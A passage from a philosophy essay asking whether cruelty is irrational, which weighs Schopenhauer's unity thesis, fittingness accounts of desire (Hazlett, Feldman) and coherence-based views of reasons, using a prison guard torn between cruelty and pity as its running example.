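4. So when he wants the prisoner to suffer instead of himself, he is mistaken about whom he is hurting.

If the second step is true, the conclusion holds for every tormentor who wants someone other than himself to suffer, including one who sleeps soundly. But remorse can't establish that step, because a guard could feel just as bad after beating someone he knew to be separate from himself. If people are separate, the guard's remorse can't be a perception of their unity, and his sleepless night needs some other explanation, such as guilt or pity.

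The idea of a single will isn't quite enough by itself, either. Someone who learned that he was also his victim would still need a reason not to want that victim to suffer. That reason can't be taken for granted, since Hassan (2025) notes in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang* that Schopenhauer himself recognized a desire for one's own misfortune, which he connected with asceticism.

Hassan suggests that readers who reject the metaphysics can keep part of the idea, that cruel people fail to give other people's interests any significant weight. This is much easier to believe, but it is a claim about reasons. It means that the prisoner's interests ought to matter to the guard, and no longer that the guard is mistaken about who the victim is.

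It also can't mean that a cruel man doesn't notice his victim's feelings. Sandra Shapshay objected that selfish and cruel people both believe they are separate from others, so this error can't explain why cruelty is worse. Hassan answers that the selfish person treats others as unreal, whereas the cruel person, like the compassionate one, takes a real interest in what the other feels. Cruelty is worse because its aim is the opposite of compassion's. This seems right, and it means a cruel guard may understand the prisoner's pain better than a colleague who walks past the cell. Schopenhauer also wrote that malice is "perfectly compatible with reason" and becomes truly terrible only when combined with it.

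### When a desire fits its object

Philosophers call an attitude fitting when its object merits it. Fear fits a charging bull but not a moth. If someone paid you to fear moths, the fear would be useful but still not fitting, because the payment wouldn't make moths dangerous.

In *The epistemology of desire and the problem of nihilism*, Hazlett (2024) similarly argues that a desire is correct if its object is good, just as a belief is correct if it is true. Gregory (2026), reviewing the book, says that a desire is accurate only if its object is good. The guard's two motives would then imply opposite things about the prisoner's suffering, and we could ask which motive is accurate.

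The condition doesn't automatically favour compassion, which meets it only if it is good that the prisoner not suffer. The problem of nihilism in Hazlett's title is that if nothing were good, it seems that every desire would be irrational. The guard's pity would then be as groundless as his cruelty.

Feldman and Hazlett hold that it is fitting to desire something if and only if it is good. They think this explains why we can criticize a sadist for wanting people to suffer. They think it also explains why, in Elizabeth Anscombe's example, we are baffled by someone who wants a saucer of mud until we learn what he thinks is good about it.

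The same principle allows two inconsistent desires to fit, because the same thing can be good in one way and bad in another, whereas a proposition can't be both true and false. A holiday in Norway would be good because it would be pleasant and bad because it would be expensive, so it is fitting both to want to go and to want not to. Feldman and Hazlett's main example is someone deciding whether to have a child. There are good reasons on both sides, and a person who felt only one of the desires would be missing something. One option can't be both better and worse overall than the other, but people can have both desires without yet judging which option is best.

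Two motives can therefore be opposed without either being mistaken. Suppose a guard wants to hurt a prisoner to learn where he has hidden a kidnapped child. Finding the child would be very good, and the prisoner's pain would be bad. The guard's desire to hurt him and any reluctance to do so could both respond to something real, even if torture would be wrong. Feldman and Hazlett make a similar point about a delicious éclair that contains poison. It is fitting to want it for its taste, although one shouldn't eat it.

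The guard who wants the prisoner to suffer for its own sake has to point to something good about the suffering itself. He might say that he enjoys it, and that enjoyment is good in some respect, like the taste of the éclair. Hassan's discussion suggests a reply that extends Butler's point about kindness. People enjoy helping others because they already care about them, so enjoyment isn't the original aim. Likewise, a cruel man enjoys someone's pain because he already wants that person to be in pain. Even if his enjoyment is worth having, it doesn't show that the pain he wanted was good in itself.

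A better answer for the guard is that the prisoner deserves to suffer. Many people think there is something good about a murderer suffering for what he did, even if they also pity him. If they are right, the guard's wish for such a man to suffer could fit, at least up to a point, and so could his pity. If the prisoner is innocent, or if nobody ever deserves to suffer, only the pity fits, though the guard's feelings would be the same in all these cases.

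Feldman and Hazlett allow that a desire can be reasonable when its object seems good to the person, even if it isn't. A guard whose officers have given him convincing but false evidence of a prisoner's crimes may be like Lois, who had no reason to suspect that her fish contained salmonella. His wish to see the prisoner suffer would not fit its object, but he might not be irrational for having it.

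### What a defender of cruelty can deny

Cruelty can fail this standard even when it passes the tests of endorsement or unity. If suffering is never good in itself, then Pike's cruelty is mistaken even though he endorses it, and Caligula's is mistaken even though it fits perfectly with everything else he values. But their mistake is wanting something bad, which is different from being incoherent. Lund, who endorses both his cruelty and his pity, is no more mistaken about the prisoner's suffering than Caligula, who feels no pity.

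Pike can resist by denying that desires can be accurate or inaccurate. According to WashU's page on the book, Hazlett's view contradicts an influential one, associated with Hume, on which desires can't be irrational. But if Pike sides with Hume, he can no longer call his pity a mistake. It would be just another desire, and he could say only that he would rather not have it.

Alternatively, Pike could accept Hazlett's standard and insist that it is good when prisoners suffer. We could then ask him why. If he says that they are dangerous or guilty, we can check whether that is true, but if he says that their suffering is simply good, we have nothing to check.

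We may be entitled to start from the belief that torturing someone for fun is wrong, as realists do when they condemn Caligula. But Pike doesn't share that belief, and the argument from distress was supposed to work without it.

### Whether incoherence is a failure to respond to reasons

The two kinds of criticism would be more closely related if incoherence were itself a way of responding badly to reasons. Benjamin Kiesewetter and others think it is, because they hold that at least one attitude in any incoherent set must be badly supported.

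One counterexample was the person who intends to go to the supermarket but doesn't intend to get on the bike he needs, though his reasons allow both the intention and the lack of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another. Suppose your evidence allows you to be either 60 or 61 percent confident of rain, and so either 40 or 39 percent confident of no rain. If you are 61 percent confident of rain and 40 percent confident of no rain, each figure is allowed, but they add up to 101 percent. Defenders can answer that evidence never allows two different precise figures. In the supermarket case, Kolodny and Errol Lord suggest that adopting the goal changes the person's reasons, so that he must then also intend the means. Kiesewetter argues that people who keep intentions they won't carry out are liable to waste resources.

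If these answers succeed, every incoherent person has at least one badly supported attitude. But a person can have a badly supported attitude and still be coherent, like the baseball fan who overrates her team's chances. And if some situations make both of the guard's desires fitting, as Feldman and Hazlett's view allows, then having both doesn't guarantee that he has made a mistake.

A defender of the five-step argument might claim that a desire for someone to suffer, as an end in itself, is never fitting. Then a guard who has both cruelty and pity is certain to have at least one unfitting desire, and on Kiesewetter's definition he would seem to be incoherent. But the same would be true of a guard who had cruelty and a fondness for tea, and of Caligula, who had no second motive. Cruel values do turn out to be incoherent on this argument, but that follows from the claim that cruelty is never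 fitting, and the guard's pity and nausea play no part. People would also have to take a side on cruelty to call him incoherent, whereas the left-liberal and the anarcho-capitalist could call Ravi's beliefs about taxes incoherent without taking a side. Kiesewetter could avoid this by requiring that the unfittingness come from the combination, but then the guard's cruelty and pity would have to clash in some way that cruelty and a fondness for tea don't.

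Other philosophers, including Michael Smith and Julia Markovits, try to derive reasons from coherence instead. If they were right, a cruel man could be ignoring his reasons because he was incoherent. But Eric Sampson objects that people can usually become coherent in more than one way, so such accounts may not settle what anyone's reasons are, or may generate reasons for almost anything. The guard would want to spare the prisoner if he became coherent by giving up his cruelty, but to beat him if he gave up his pity instead.
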